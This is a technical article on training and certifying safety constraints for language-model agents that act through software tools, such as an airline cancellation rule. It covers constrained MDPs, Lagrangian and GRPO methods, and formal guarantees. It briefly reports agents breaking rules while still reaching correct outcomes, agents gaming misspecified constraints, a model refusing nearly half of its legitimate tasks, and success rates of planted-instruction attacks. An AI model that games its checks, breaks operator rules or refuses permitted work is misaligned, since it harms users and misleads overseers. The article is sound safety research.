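# Verifiable safety constraints for learning agents that act in software environments

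## Training an agent under constraints when its actions are software operations

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions in sequence and receives the result of each. Training adjusts the rule behind those choices to improve the agent's performance at a task. In much of the research on safe learning, the agent drives a robot or a simulated body, and safety means keeping that body out of dangerous places. Other agents act only on software. They book flights, edit files, send messages and write to databases, and a large language model usually chooses their actions.

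Software actions can do damage, some of it irreversible, so developers put limits on these agents. For example, an agent may be forbidden to refund more than the fare, delete anything outside one folder, or cancel anything before a certain check. Showing someone else that such a limit holds requires quite different tools from training an agent under it.

### An airline agent and one of its rules

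*$\tau$-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that serve users through software tools, includes an airline customer-service agent with a written rulebook. The agent may cancel only whole trips, and if the customer has already used any segment, it must hand the case to a human. Cancellation also requires one of four grounds. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's calls, quotes them: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. We use only the flown-flight rule here, because it is simple enough to follow all the way through.

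*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) translates the airline rulebook of *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), the benchmark's successor, into logic. The agent's tools include Get-Resv, which looks up a reservation; No-Flown, which returns "true" if the customer has flown none of the flights; Cancel-Resv, which cancels the reservation; and Refund-Resv, which refunds it.

A *tool call* is one use of such a tool. It consists of the tool's name, arguments such as a reservation number, and the result the software returns. Some calls only read the airline's database, and others change it. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the last action. The *trace* of a run is the ordered record of its tool calls. The rulebook in *$\tau^2$-Bench* allows the agent to make only one call at a time, so for any two calls in a trace, one came before the other.

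He and colleagues write the flown-flight rule as a formula over the trace:

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel-Resv}.\ \exists c':\text{No-Flown}.\quad c' \prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\mathrm{rid}=c.\mathrm{rid}\ \wedge\ c'.r=\text{true}$$

Every cancellation $c$ must follow a check $c'$ ($c' \prec c$) that returned "true" for the same reservation number (rid). An agent can break the rule by skipping the check, running it too late, checking the wrong reservation, or cancelling after the check returned "false".

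Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, booked 12 hours ago. One trace satisfies the formula and the other does not:

| Step | Permitted trace | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv("RES123") → reservation details | Get-Resv("RES123") → reservation details |
| 2 | No-Flown("RES123") → true | Hours-Diff(booking time, now) → 12 |
| 3 | Hours-Diff(booking time, now) → 12 | Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other") → cancelled |
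| 4 | Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other") → cancelled | |

The cancellation goes through in both cases because, as He and colleagues point out, the airline's interface does not enforce the rule. If the customer has not taken any of the flights, both runs leave the database in the same state, so a tester who looks only at the final database cannot tell them apart.

That is a good reason to keep two separate scores. The *reward* measures how well the agent did the task. In this example, it is 1 if RES123 ends up cancelled as the customer asked. The *cost* measures how far a run or action breaks a safety rule, for example 1 for each cancellation without a valid check. Both traces earn a reward of 1, but only the forbidden one has a nonzero cost.

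### The constrained problem

In machine learning the *policy* is the trained rule that gives the probability of each next action from what the agent has seen so far. (The airline's written policy is a different thing, and "rulebook" is the safer word for it.) When the policy is a language model, its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which researchers write as $\theta$. Training is a search for good values of $\theta$, and with safety constraints the search has this form:

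$$\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g_i(\theta)\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that falls as the model gets better at its task. Each of the $m$ functions $g_i(\theta)$ measures one safety constraint. It is negative when the model meets the constraint with room to spare, zero exactly at the limit, and positive when the model breaks it. Setting the limit at zero is only a convention, so for "at most 5 of something", $g_i(\theta)$ is the amount minus 5. The values of $\theta$ that satisfy $g_i(\theta) \le 0$ for every $i$ make up the *constraint set*, and the problem is to find the lowest loss inside it.

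Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study fine-tuning of language models, which is further training of an existing model on new data. A model that learns a new task this way may lose some of its safe behaviour. Their loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the new examples, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. For safety, they keep a second dataset of prompts with safe answers and measure how far the log-probability of each safe answer has dropped since before fine-tuning. If the model used to give a safe answer probability 0.5 and now gives it 0.25, the drop is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The standard constraint in this area, which they take as their baseline and then criticise, is that the average drop stay below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the notation of the basic problem,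 $g(\theta)$ is the average drop minus $\varepsilon$.

Many developers instead add the safety term to the loss with a fixed weight, but then a large enough gain on the task outweighs any loss of safety. The constrained problem excludes any model with $g_i(\theta)>0$, however low its loss.

Fine-tuning of this kind works on text that already exists. An agent is harder to train because its own actions change what comes next: once it has cancelled a reservation, every later lookup returns a cancelled one. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ and a limit $d$:

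$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return, meaning the total reward of a run averaged over the runs that the policy $\pi$ might produce. $J_c(\pi)$ is the same average for the total cost. Setting $L=-J_r$ and $g=J_c-d$ gives the basic problem again. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that multiplies rewards and costs at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$, so later ones count less. A conversation with an airline is short enough not to need the discount. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the costs of a finite run without discounting and requires the expected sum to stay below a budget. Many training methods handle the limit through a Lagrange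 multiplier, a weight on violations that is adjusted up and down during training.

Rao and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman, who published a book on it in 1999. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one of the worked cases is a queue at a single server. So the theory has dealt with software-like systems from early on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, names constrained decision processes as a common way to model safety when an agent plans.

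For the airline agent, let $c$ be 1 whenever the agent cancels without a valid check and 0 otherwise. Without a discount, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected number of improper cancellations per run. A limit of $d=0.02$ allows two per hundred runs on average.

Under the Markov assumption, the cost of a cancellation can depend only on the present state and action, but the rule depends on whether a valid check happened earlier, perhaps ten calls back. Putting the history into the state solves this. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does so by treating the model as a probabilistic policy over a growing text that contains the user's request and all the reasoning, tool calls and results so far. The state then shows whether a valid check has taken place, so the cost is well defined.

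The number of states is enormous because hardly any long conversation occurs twice, and the set of possible actions is unbounded because the agent writes its arguments as free text. For a small system with known probabilities, one can list every state and compute the best permitted policy exactly, but nobody can do this for a language model. Training has to estimate $J_c$ from a sample of runs and use that estimate to adjust $\theta$, so a model that appeared to meet the limit during training may still break it.

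### What a certificate consists of

A *certificate* is a checkable argument that a stated constraint holds. It consists of the exact claim, the assumptions under which the claim holds, and a procedure for checking it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes much the same parts under other names: a safety specification, which supplies the content of the claim; a model of the world in which the system acts, which contains most of the assumptions; and a verifier, which is the checking procedure and produces a quantitative guarantee about the other two.

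Guarantees can be absolute or probabilistic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The airline agent could have either kind of guarantee.

A probabilistic certificate might claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of runs contain an improper cancellation. A test of 300 independent runs with no violations is just enough to support this claim, because a policy with a true violation rate of 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The main assumption is that the test runs resemble the agent's runs in service. If customers start making requests that no test case covered, the count is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim about service.

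The other kind rests on proof. He and colleagues have the agent write out a plan before it acts, and a program verifier then tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the formula, including paths that tests would miss. The proof relies on an assumption about the software, that each tool behaves as its description states. If No-Flown reads from a table that is a day out of date, the proof is still valid, but the agent may cancel a trip that the customer has half flown.

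### Aim, result and meaning

When a developer calls an agent "trained to be safe", the phrase can mean that training aimed at a safety constraint, that the trained agent meets the constraint, or that the constraint matches what people intended. People often confuse these claims.

Whether an agent was trained to stay within a constraint is the easiest question to settle, because we can check whether the training procedure set a limit on a cost. This training aim matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning reached high returns on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, but broke the cost limits.

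A policy trained to meet a cost limit can still exceed it. In the same tests, Constrained Policy Optimization, which has theoretical backing for staying near the limit, kept to it less consistently than simpler methods based on Lagrange multipliers. Its theory assumes exact quantities, but the implementation uses approximations. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. The model should never leave the constraint set once it is inside, but the method estimates $g$ and its gradient from small random batches of data, and the noise can push the model out. They suggest tightening the limit slightly as a buffer. Even a policy that satisfies $J_c(\pi)\le d$ does so only on average, so it can still wrongly cancel a particular customer's ticket. As *Physical AI* points out, a constraint on expected cost cannot certify an individual action.

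Rule compliance therefore has to be measured separately from task outcomes. He et al. gave Claude Opus 4.6 the airline rulebook in plain language, with no other safeguard, and set it 50 tasks. It broke no rule in 82% of them. It reached the intended outcome in 64%, but did so without a violation in only 52%. The difference is six tasks in which the database ended up correct but the agent broke a rule along the way, and a developer who checked only outcomes would have counted them as successes. The experiment tested instructions, not constrained training. It also used one attempt per task at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may well do better.

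Meaning is the hardest of the three, because testing against a formula cannot show that the formula is the wrong one. The flown-flight rule, for example, has been formalized in two different ways. He et al. forbid a cancellation without a prior check. *NOMOS* attaches a condition called "has_flown_segment" to the cancel call, which appears to forbid cancelling a trip that the customer has partly flown. An agent that cancels an unflown trip without checking violates only the first version. The formula from He et al. also sets no time limit, so a check in the morning would permit a cancellation in the evening, after the first flight has left, which the airline presumably would not want.

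*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this gap into a suite of small test environments for learning agents. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures the behaviour the designers wanted. Where the two differ, an agent can earn a high reward while scoring poorly on the performance function. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that agents can similarly game a safety constraint that is specified wrongly.

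A written rule can lose its meaning when it is translated into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. This range comes from one benchmark and one formal language, so it may not apply to airline rules. For the airline, He and colleagues ended up with 24 formulas after having people check every formula by hand, clause by clause, against the rulebook. Even so, while auditing their results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out.

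## Average, probable and absolute constraints in training

Even if the formula for the flown-flight rule is right and every improper cancellation adds 1 to the cost, the developer still has to decide how many to tolerate and how to count them. The four usual ways to set this limit permit quite different agents.

Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, here the number of improper cancellations. Let $x$ be the input, which consists of the customer's request and the contents of the database when the run starts.

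| Demand | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | Constant violations on one kind of request, if the agent behaves well on the rest |
| Probability limit | $\Pr(C>0)\le\delta$ | Rare runs with any number of violations in them |
| Limit at every input | $\mathbb{E}[C\mid x]\le d$ for every $x$ | Occasional violations on any request |
| No violation in any run | $C=0$ in every run that can occur | No violation at all |

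An average limit and a probability limit can give different results when a single run can do a lot of damage. If each wrongly cancelled booking has a cost of 1, an agent that cancels 500 bookings in one run out of a thousand easily meets a probability limit of 1%, but its average cost is 0.5 per run, fifty times an average limit of 0.01. If the cost is instead 1 for any run with a violation and 0 for the others, the two limits are equivalent. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses costs of this kind so that a developer can write the limit as a violation rate.

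Both limits can hide a group of customers whom the agent always fails. Say 1% of customers ask to cancel several trips at once, and the agent skips the check for all of them and for nobody else. The violation rate is 1%, which meets a 1% limit. Boero, Hounie and colleagues make this objection to average limits in *Everywhere Learning* (2026). They add that several constraints can each hold on average even when no group of inputs satisfies them all. They propose instead a limit that holds at almost every input, meaning that the only exceptions are sets of inputs with probability zero.

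A limit of 1% at every input would still allow about 100 violations in 10,000 runs, but no request could have more than a 1% risk. A limit of zero is the same as the no-violation rule, because costs cannot be negative and a single violation would raise the average above zero.

### Two policies and the price of a violation

Policy A completes 90% of tasks and violates the rule in 5% of runs. Policy B completes 80% and never violates it. No run contains more than one violation, and the agent may choose between A and B at random before each run.

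If the agent uses A in a fraction $p$ of runs, it completes $80+10p$ percent of tasks and violates the rule in $5p$ percent of runs. An average limit of 1% therefore caps $p$ at one fifth, and the best permitted agent completes 82% of tasks. Over 10,000 runs, it uses A 2,000 times and violates the rule 100 times on average.

A no-violation rule leaves only B, at 80%. Whether the one-fifth mixture meets a limit at every input depends on where A's violations fall. If A always violates the rule on one kind of request that makes up 5% of the traffic, the mixture violates it in 20% of runs on those requests. It would meet an average limit of 1% but far exceed a 1% limit applied to every input.

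The *Lagrange multiplier* is the price of a violation, in units of reward. Training with a multiplier $\lambda$ scores a policy as

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

where $J_r$ is the average reward (here the completion rate), $J_c$ is the average cost and $d$ is the limit. Leaving aside the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for every policy, A scores $0.90-0.05\lambda$ and B scores $0.80$. The two are equal at $\lambda=2$. That is also the rate at which a looser limit buys performance: if the limit goes from 1% to 2%, the agent can use A in two fifths of runs and complete 84% of tasks, two points more for one more point of violations.

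### Primal-dual training, step by step

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so primal-dual training looks for it while it trains the policy. It starts from some value of $\lambda$, often zero, and repeats four steps:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, and the training program records the reward and the cost of each run.
2. The program scores each run as its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost.
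3. It adjusts the weights so that runs with higher scores become more likely.
4. It compares the average cost with the limit and changes the price.

For the last step, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, give the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr)$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. "Primal" refers to the update of the policy and "dual" to the update of the price.

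Suppose again that the policies are A and B, with $\eta=10$, and that training finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, which real training does only roughly. When the multiplier is below 2, the best policy is A, and each round adds $10\times(0.05-0.01)=0.4$ to the multiplier. Above 2, the best policy is B, and each round subtracts $10\times 0.01=0.1$. The multiplier therefore climbs to about 2 and stays near it, with one round of A for every four rounds of B. Averaged over the rounds, this gives exactly the optimal mixture, but when training stops, the final policy is either A or B.

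In *AL-COLE*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) trained neural network classifiers to predict reoffending while limiting how much a change of gender or race could alter the prediction. Under the ordinary method, the multipliers oscillated, and so did compliance with the constraints. One remedy is to save many versions of the model and pick one at random for each prediction, but Boero and colleagues consider this impractical because the developer has to store and run all the versions.

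They prefer an *augmented* Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the example, this penalty breaks the tie at a multiplier of 2 in favour of the one-fifth mixture, so training has a single point to converge to, provided the policy can represent a mixture. On the reoffending data, the final model from augmented Lagrangian training changed its prediction in 1.5% of cases when the gender was flipped, compared with 7.6% for the final model from ordinary Lagrangian training.

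The older and simpler approach is a fixed penalty in the reward, where the developer chooses $\lambda$ once and doesn't change it. A fixed penalty can't steer training to the optimal mixture of A and B. A penalty of 1.9 produces A, with a violation rate of 5%, and a penalty of 2.1 produces B, with no violations. At exactly 2, every mixture scores the same, so the reward doesn't favor the optimal one. The break-even penalty also depends on the policies' completion and violation rates. If better tools raise A's completion rate to 95%, the break-even penalty rises to 3, and a penalty of 2.5 produces A instead of B.

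Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) make a theoretical version of this complaint in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. They point out that the classical guarantees for learning from samples apply to the penalised objective as a whole. A model can therefore do well on reward minus penalty, even on new data, and still violate the requirement that the penalty represents.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts how far the policy may move in each update. Within that range, it looks for the change that raises the reward most while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. Girstl and colleagues describe it as an extension of an existing trust-region method. The Safety Gym tests showed that it can still exceed the limit.

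### Language models trained against a limit

Constrained training of language models began with chat assistants, and Girgis and colleagues trace two early lines of work. In Safe RLHF (2023), Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a model helpful, to maximise reward subject to limits on separate safety costs. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the individual parts of a combined reward and used multipliers to adjust their weights. Both dealt mainly with what a model writes, but for an agent with tools, the cost has to cover a whole run of actions.

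Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO does not need a second network to predict future reward, but it complicates the use of a Lagrange multiplier.

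Girgis and colleagues show that the obvious way to add a constraint, computing reward minus $\lambda$ times cost for each attempt and then standardising the result, distorts the weights that the multipliers are meant to set. The standard deviation of the combined score depends on all the multipliers, so raising one changes the relative weight of everything else. The method also shrinks the weight of rare violations. If two constraints have equal multipliers, and in a group of 16 attempts eight break the first and one breaks the second, the standard deviations of the two costs are 0.5 and about 0.24, so the rarer violation gets about half the effective weight.

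Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately, then combines them. They concede that this no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery that runs down, they set both violation limits at 1%, and training was more stable than when they standardised the combined score. They also report better compliance on a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with no loss of performance.

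Standardising does not help when a group contains no violations, because the group then gives the policy no information about the constraint. If an agent violates a rule in 1% of runs, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16. Rare violations also make updates to the penalty weight unreliable. If the limit is 1% and the policy's true violation rate is 2%, a batch of 100 runs will show no violations about 13% of the time, and the penalty weight will then fall when it should rise.

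*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Constrained GRPO to an agent that plays a family doctor. Its only actions are to ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer the patient to a specialist. The 2,428 cases come from real visits, and another language model plays the patient. The main safety failure is treating a patient who needed a specialist. Needless referrals also count as a failure, because otherwise the agent could avoid the first by referring everyone.

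They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, and tested it on 485 cases, of which 201 required a referral:

| Version | Missed referrals | Needless referrals | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6% | 21.1% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 83.6% | 28.5% | 48.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 82.1% | 26.1% | 52.2% |

Constrained GRPO did best on diagnosis and missed the fewest referrals. But it still missed 165 of 201 referrals, only three fewer than ordinary GRPO, and that difference could easily be chance. A stronger model does not remove the problem by itself. Claude Opus 4.7, with no training on the task, had the best diagnoses of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it missed 67.2% of the referrals.

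Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal safety guarantee, because it optimises a penalised substitute for the constrained problem. They also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once the multiplier reaches 6, it can't rise further however badly the agent violates the constraint, and the method behaves like a fixed penalty of 6.

Other researchers train tool-using agents for safety without any limit. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) have the agent plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then either call a tool or refuse. The agent attempts each task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to 3. Correct formatting adds up to 2 points, and the only explicit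 penalty is for long-winded turns. Safety is therefore one part of a fixed sum.

The results varied by model. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks and harmless counterparts, training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusal rate on malicious tasks from 74% to 87%. Its score on the harmless tasks it did not refuse rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Phi-4 started out very cautious, and training made it more useful but less safe. Its refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of attacks that planted instructions in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

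That may well be a good tradeoff for Phi-4, which had been refusing almost half of its legitimate tasks. But the reward could not have prevented it, because training had no upper limit on harm. Pairwise judging is also weak as a safety standard because if all four attempts break a rule, the least bad one still wins its comparisons, and training makes it more likely.

### What duality proves about averages

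The case for Lagrangian training rests on *duality*. The original problem is to find the best policy within the limit. The dual problem is to find the Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight, that makes the best achievable penalized score as low as possible. The dual problem's optimal value is at least as high as the original's, and the difference is the *duality gap*. If the gap is zero, a search over multipliers finds the original problem's optimal value.

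In this example, a duality gap appears only when the developer cannot mix A and B. With a Lagrange multiplier of 2, the dual value is 0.82, which the one-fifth mixture attains, so the gap is zero. If the developer must ship either A or B, only B meets the 1% limit, and the best permitted completion rate is 0.80. The dual value is still 0.82, so the gap is two percentage points, and changing the multiplier cannot make the mixture available.

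Girstl and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and colleagues that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. As with A and B, the intuition is that if every policy is available, so is every mixture of policies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual extra assumption, *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to meet every limit with a margin. B is such a policy when the average limit is 1%.

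A no-violation rule written as an average limit of zero fails Slater's condition, because no policy can have a violation rate below zero. For the same reason, the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease during training. In the example, any multiplier above 2 is enough to select B. But if we add a third policy that completes 81% of tasks and violates the rule once in 10,000 runs, the multiplier has to exceed 100. With policies that violate the rule ever more rarely, there may be no finite multiplier that works, and it is simpler to block the forbidden call outright.

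A zero gap makes two optimal values equal, but training can still alternate between A and B. Girstl and colleagues conclude from the zero gap that Lagrangian training is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy given infinite data, which is too strong if it means the policy from the last round. In *AL-COLE*, Boero and colleagues note that ordinary dual methods can need averaging or randomisation even on convex problems.

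The theorem also concerns the set of all policies, but training adjusts the weights of one network. That network may be unable to represent some mixtures, and the reward and cost are non-convex functions of its weights. Gradient methods can get stuck on such functions or stop at a local optimum.

### Learning the constraint from samples

A developer can measure the average cost only on a sample of cases, so the true average remains unknown. Chamon and Ribeiro defined what it means to learn under constraints in this situation by extending the classical idea of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which a learner with enough data is very likely to get close to the best possible model.

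Their constrained version has two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Given enough independent samples, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a model whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best that the constraints allow. The model may exceed each average limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Where a limit applies at every input, the model must respect it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over inputs, so even a learner that meets these requirements may return a model that breaks the limit on a small share of inputs.

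Chamon and Ribeiro's main statistical claim is that constraints make learning no harder. If the losses are bounded, any class of models that is learnable without constraints is learnable with them, and the number of samples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal H}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how many different patterns the class of models can fit.

The follow-up paper, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), corrects this in one respect. It constructs a problem with two candidate models, where the better one meets two limits exactly. Any sampling error, in either direction, makes that model appear to break one of them. A learner that enforces the constraints on the sample therefore picks the worse model almost every time, and more data does not help.

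They get around this by solving the dual problem on the sample. They prove a bound on the resulting error that depends on the number of samples, how flexible the network is and how hard the constraints are to satisfy. The part of the bound that comes from the network's limited flexibility does not shrink with more data. It affects how well the solution performs the task, but not the tolerance on the constraints. Boero and colleagues show in *AL-COLE* that the augmented Lagrangian can remove this part, under smoothness conditions on the losses and the network. To reach such a solution, though, training must get ever closer to the lowest possible loss for each value of the Lagrange multipliers, and there is no practical way to check this for a large network.

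### Limits at every input

An average limit needs only one multiplier, while a limit at every input needs a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each input. *Everywhere Learning*, by Boero and colleagues, centres on these per-input multipliers. Training raises $\lambda(x)$ for inputs where the model has difficulty meeting the limit, so the hardest cases get the most weight, even if they are rare.

A sample may not include rare inputs. *Everywhere Learning* gives an example in which the task is to choose a number $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible, subject to $\theta\le x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The correct choice is $\theta=0$. A learner that is given $N$ sampled values of $x$ will choose the smallest of them, which satisfies the constraint on the whole sample but breaks it for every smaller $x$. With 99 samples, it breaks the constraint on about 1% of inputs on average. More samples reduce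 that share, but it never reaches zero.

The learned solution can approach the true optimum arbitrarily slowly, depending on how often small values of $x$ occur. Boero and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the ideal multiplier is bounded, so that no input is both extremely important and extremely rare. When the assumption fails, they cap the multipliers, which makes the problem learnable but weakens the constraint. They prove that the cap is equivalent to letting the model break the limit at some inputs for a fixed penalty.

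For convex problems, the dual method then returns a model that is nearly optimal and meets the limit on nearly all inputs. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because they are not convex. Several networks may achieve the lowest score at the final multipliers (the weights on the constraints), and the theorem guarantees only that at least one of them is good. In the two-policy example, A, B and all their mixtures tie at a multiplier of 2, but only those that use A in at most a fifth of runs meet the limit. Boero and colleagues leave a guarantee for every such network to future work.

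The method had encouraging results on a network trained to predict whether a given team of software agents would solve a coding problem. The problems came from two sources, one much rarer in the training data than the other. Compared with ordinary training, training with capped multipliers raised accuracy on the rare source by 10.0% and lowered it on the common source by 0.7%. However, the network only judged other agents' workflows and took no actions itself.

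### Why this does not certify the trained network

Suppose a developer trains the airline agent with a 1% limit on violations, and it violates the rule in 0.8% of runs in the last batch. The theorems do not yet establish anything about this particular agent, even though they seem to imply that a good solution on samples is a good solution in general.

The theorems describe the solution of an optimisation problem, which may not be the network that training produces. Chamon and Ribeiro observe that gradient descent does not guarantee that a network satisfies its constraints, and that with non-convex problems it can be hard to find any network that does. Low loss and a stable multiplier are encouraging, but they would also occur with many networks that are not the solution.

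The theorem also requires an impractical number of samples for large neural networks, because $d_{\mathcal H}$ generally grows with the number of weights. If it equalled the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 70 trillion samples, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Real networks usually need far fewer, but the evidence for their safety must then come from outside the theorem.

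Agents pose a further problem because the theory assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution. That assumption fits a classifier, which receives its inputs from outside, but the airline agent's own calls affect what it sees, so every update to the weights changes which situations arise. Treating the customer's request and the initial database as the input and the whole run as the output fixes this, but the loss then depends on how the software and the customer behave as well as on the model.

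Finally, the training runs are biased evidence because training adjusted the weights in response to the violations in those runs. A low violation rate on the same cases partly reflects that adjustment. The theorems therefore need a bound that covers every network training might have chosen, and that bound requires many samples. If the developer freezes the weights and tests the network on fresh cases, the bound has to cover only that network. A few hundred runs can then support a claim that would otherwise require trillions, even if training never found the optimum.

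## How constraints on digital actions differ from constraints on physical states

Testing on fresh cases supports a claim about the share of runs that break a rule. Robotics researchers often want a proof that covers every run from a region of starting points. Their methods for proving this rely on facts about physical motion that have no counterpart in a reservation database. But software has other advantages that make a proof much easier for some rules.

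### Safe sets and barrier functions

A robot's state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as its position, heading and speed. An engineer describes the safe states with a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside:

$$\mathcal C=\{x:\ h(x)\ge 0\}$$

(The sign is the reverse of that for $g_i$ in training.) For a cart rolling towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall in metres. The cart is safe if $\mathcal C$ is *forward invariant*, meaning that every path that starts in $\mathcal C$ stays there.

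Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic test for invariance to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that it is enough to look at the edge: $h$ must not be falling there. A *control barrier function* extends this test to the whole safe set. Let $u$ be the control input, such as a motor setting, and let $\dot h(x,u)$ be the rate at which $h$ changes. At every state $x$, there must be an available input $u$ with

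$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. So $h$ may fall quickly far from the edge, but only slowly near it, and not at all on the edge itself. If the controller sets the cart's speed $u$ directly, then $\dot h=-u$. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the condition becomes $u\le 0.5h$, so the cart may do 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall, but only 0.5 when it is 1 metre away.

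Ames and colleagues state the main theorem for a smooth $h$ with a nonzero slope along the edge of $\mathcal C$. Any controller keeps the system in $\mathcal C$ if it always picks an input that satisfies the condition and its output does not jump as the state changes. If noise pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back. An engineer can also add a filter after an existing controller to replace each unsafe input with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. For example, if the controller outputs 3 metres per second at 4 metres from the wall, the filter sends the motor 2 metres per second instead.

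The problem is harder if the motor sets the cart's acceleration, because the cart can then be moving too fast to stop in time while it is still well short of the wall. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) explain in *POLICEd RL* that the standard condition does not cover this case, and that the extensions that cover it need a model of how the robot moves.

### Reachability proofs and their horizons

*Reachability analysis* checks whether a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps, $K$. A verifier starts with a region of possible starting states and computes a region that contains every state the system could be in after each step. If none of these regions overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe for $K$ steps. Exact regions are usually too hard to compute, so the verifier encloses each one in a larger box. An overlap between a box and the unsafe set therefore does not prove that the system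 can reach an unsafe state.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained neural network controllers that such an analysis could certify. They began with a proof for one step and lengthened the horizon as training went on, while keeping a record of the regions that came close to a violation. Where one controller could not cover all the starting states, they trained extra ones for the rest. They compared the results with five other safe-learning methods:

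| System | Numbers in the state | Steps proved safe | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that follows a lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

In tests from ten million sampled starting states, the controllers also stayed safe for complete episodes of 500 steps. But the proofs extend only to the horizon in the table, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker guarantee than forward invariance. Getting a proof for the lane follower also meant a lower average reward, 214 compared with 383 for the best alternative. And the proofs apply to the neural networks used to model the cars and drones, not to their true physics.

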